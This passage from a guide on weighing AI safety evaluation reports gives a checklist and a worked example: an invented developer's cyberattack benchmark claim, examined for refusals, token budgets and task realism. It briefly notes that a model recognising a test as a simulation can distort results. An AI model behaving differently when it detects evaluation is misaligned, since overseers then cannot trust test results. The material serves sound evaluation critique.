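| The model cannot do it | Weak prompts, refusals, tight limits, a threshold set too high | Leaked questions, several attempts, lenient marking |
| The safeguards hold | Weak attacks, short conversations, a grader that misses harmful answers | A grader that flags harmless answers |
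| The new model is safer than the old one | Any difference between the two tests | None |

Too few questions can undermine any of these claims. Comparisons are the hardest to trust, because an error in either model's score can reverse them.

A reader can't assume that an unclear report of misbehaviour understates the problem. An autograder with many false alarms can make a well-behaved model look harmful, and so can a test that the model recognises as a simulation. Such a report still usually justifies a closer look.

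### A procedure for readers

These considerations suggest working through an unclear report in a fixed order:

1. Name the claim in a form that could be false. "The model is safe" is too vague, but "the model cannot help a novice rescue a failed virology experiment" will do.
2. List the missing details that could reverse that claim, and set the others aside.
3. For each one, ask whether careful evaluators would normally report it. The developer's earlier reports and its competitors' recent ones are the best guide.
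4. Look for the detail elsewhere, such as in supplements, the paper that introduced the benchmark, or outside testers' reports.
5. Ask the authors, and ask for the record behind the answer.
6. State a conclusion that goes no further than the evidence, and name what is still missing.

Suppose another invented developer publishes this about a new model:

> We tested the model on 120 cyberattack tasks. It solved 37 of them (31%), below our 50% threshold. An independent institute reviewed our methods. We conclude that the model cannot break into a company network without expert help.

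The claim that the model cannot break into a network without an expert depends on the model solving fewer than half of the tasks even at its best, and on the tasks resembling a real break-in.

Some of the missing details can't reverse this. The developer doesn't say how many times it ran the test, but the 95% interval for 37 out of 120 is 23% to 40%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If some tasks had leaked, the model's real score would be lower. Refusals are more serious, because if the model refused 50 tasks, it solved 37 of the 70 it attempted, or 53%. The token budget also matters, because a 59% improvement, the largest that UK AISI saw when it raised the budget, would lift 31% to 49%. The developer also hasn't said when it chose the threshold or what the tasks involved.

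The reader next asks how often careful evaluators would leave these details out. The developer's last two reports both named the version tested and counted its refusals, so the reader guesses that a sound team would omit this information only 20% of the time. Under the earlier assumption about weak teams, confidence that the testers handled refusals properly falls from 60% to 24%. For token budgets, the reader guesses that 90% of sound teams would omit them, because the EvalEval Coalition found that none of the agentic benchmark results it checked recorded limits on the agent. Confidence in the budget therefore falls only from 60% to 59%, and the reader still has about the same 40% doubt as before. All these rates are guesses, but stating them lets someone who disagrees say which one is wrong.

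According to a supplement on the developer's website, the testers used a version without safeguards, which refused two tasks, so the biggest worry disappears. The developer also set the threshold at 50% in a plan it filed before the test. However, the paper that introduced the benchmark describes each task as a single step in an attack, such as finding a password in a file. The institute states that it read the test plan but not the logs.

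The reader then writes to the developer to ask, "How did you decide when to stop each attempt?" and to request the logs. Asking "Did you give the model a large enough budget?" would encourage the developer to say yes. Higgins, Altman and Sterne recommend open questions for this reason, such as asking researchers how they decided which treatment the next patient should get. The developer replies that it stopped every attempt at two million tokens. It had also tried five million tokens on 20 of the tasks, and the model solved nine of them instead of six. It sends the logs for those 20 tasks. A score of nine out of 20 has an interval of about 26% to 66%, so the test can't show whether the model would stay below 50% with the larger budget.

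The reader can now write a conclusion:

> With two million tokens per attempt, a version of the model without safeguards solved 31% of 120 single-step cyberattack tasks. More tokens raised its score on a small sample, so 31% is probably a lower bound. The evidence does not show whether the model could break into a company network without expert help.

A company choosing a model to draft its emails can probably stop there. A regulator deciding whether the developer should let anyone download the model should assume it might have the ability, and ask for a rerun with a larger budget and tasks that cover a whole attack. Even if the developer had never replied, the regulator could have rejected the published conclusion simply because the tests covered single steps and the conclusion was about a whole break-in.
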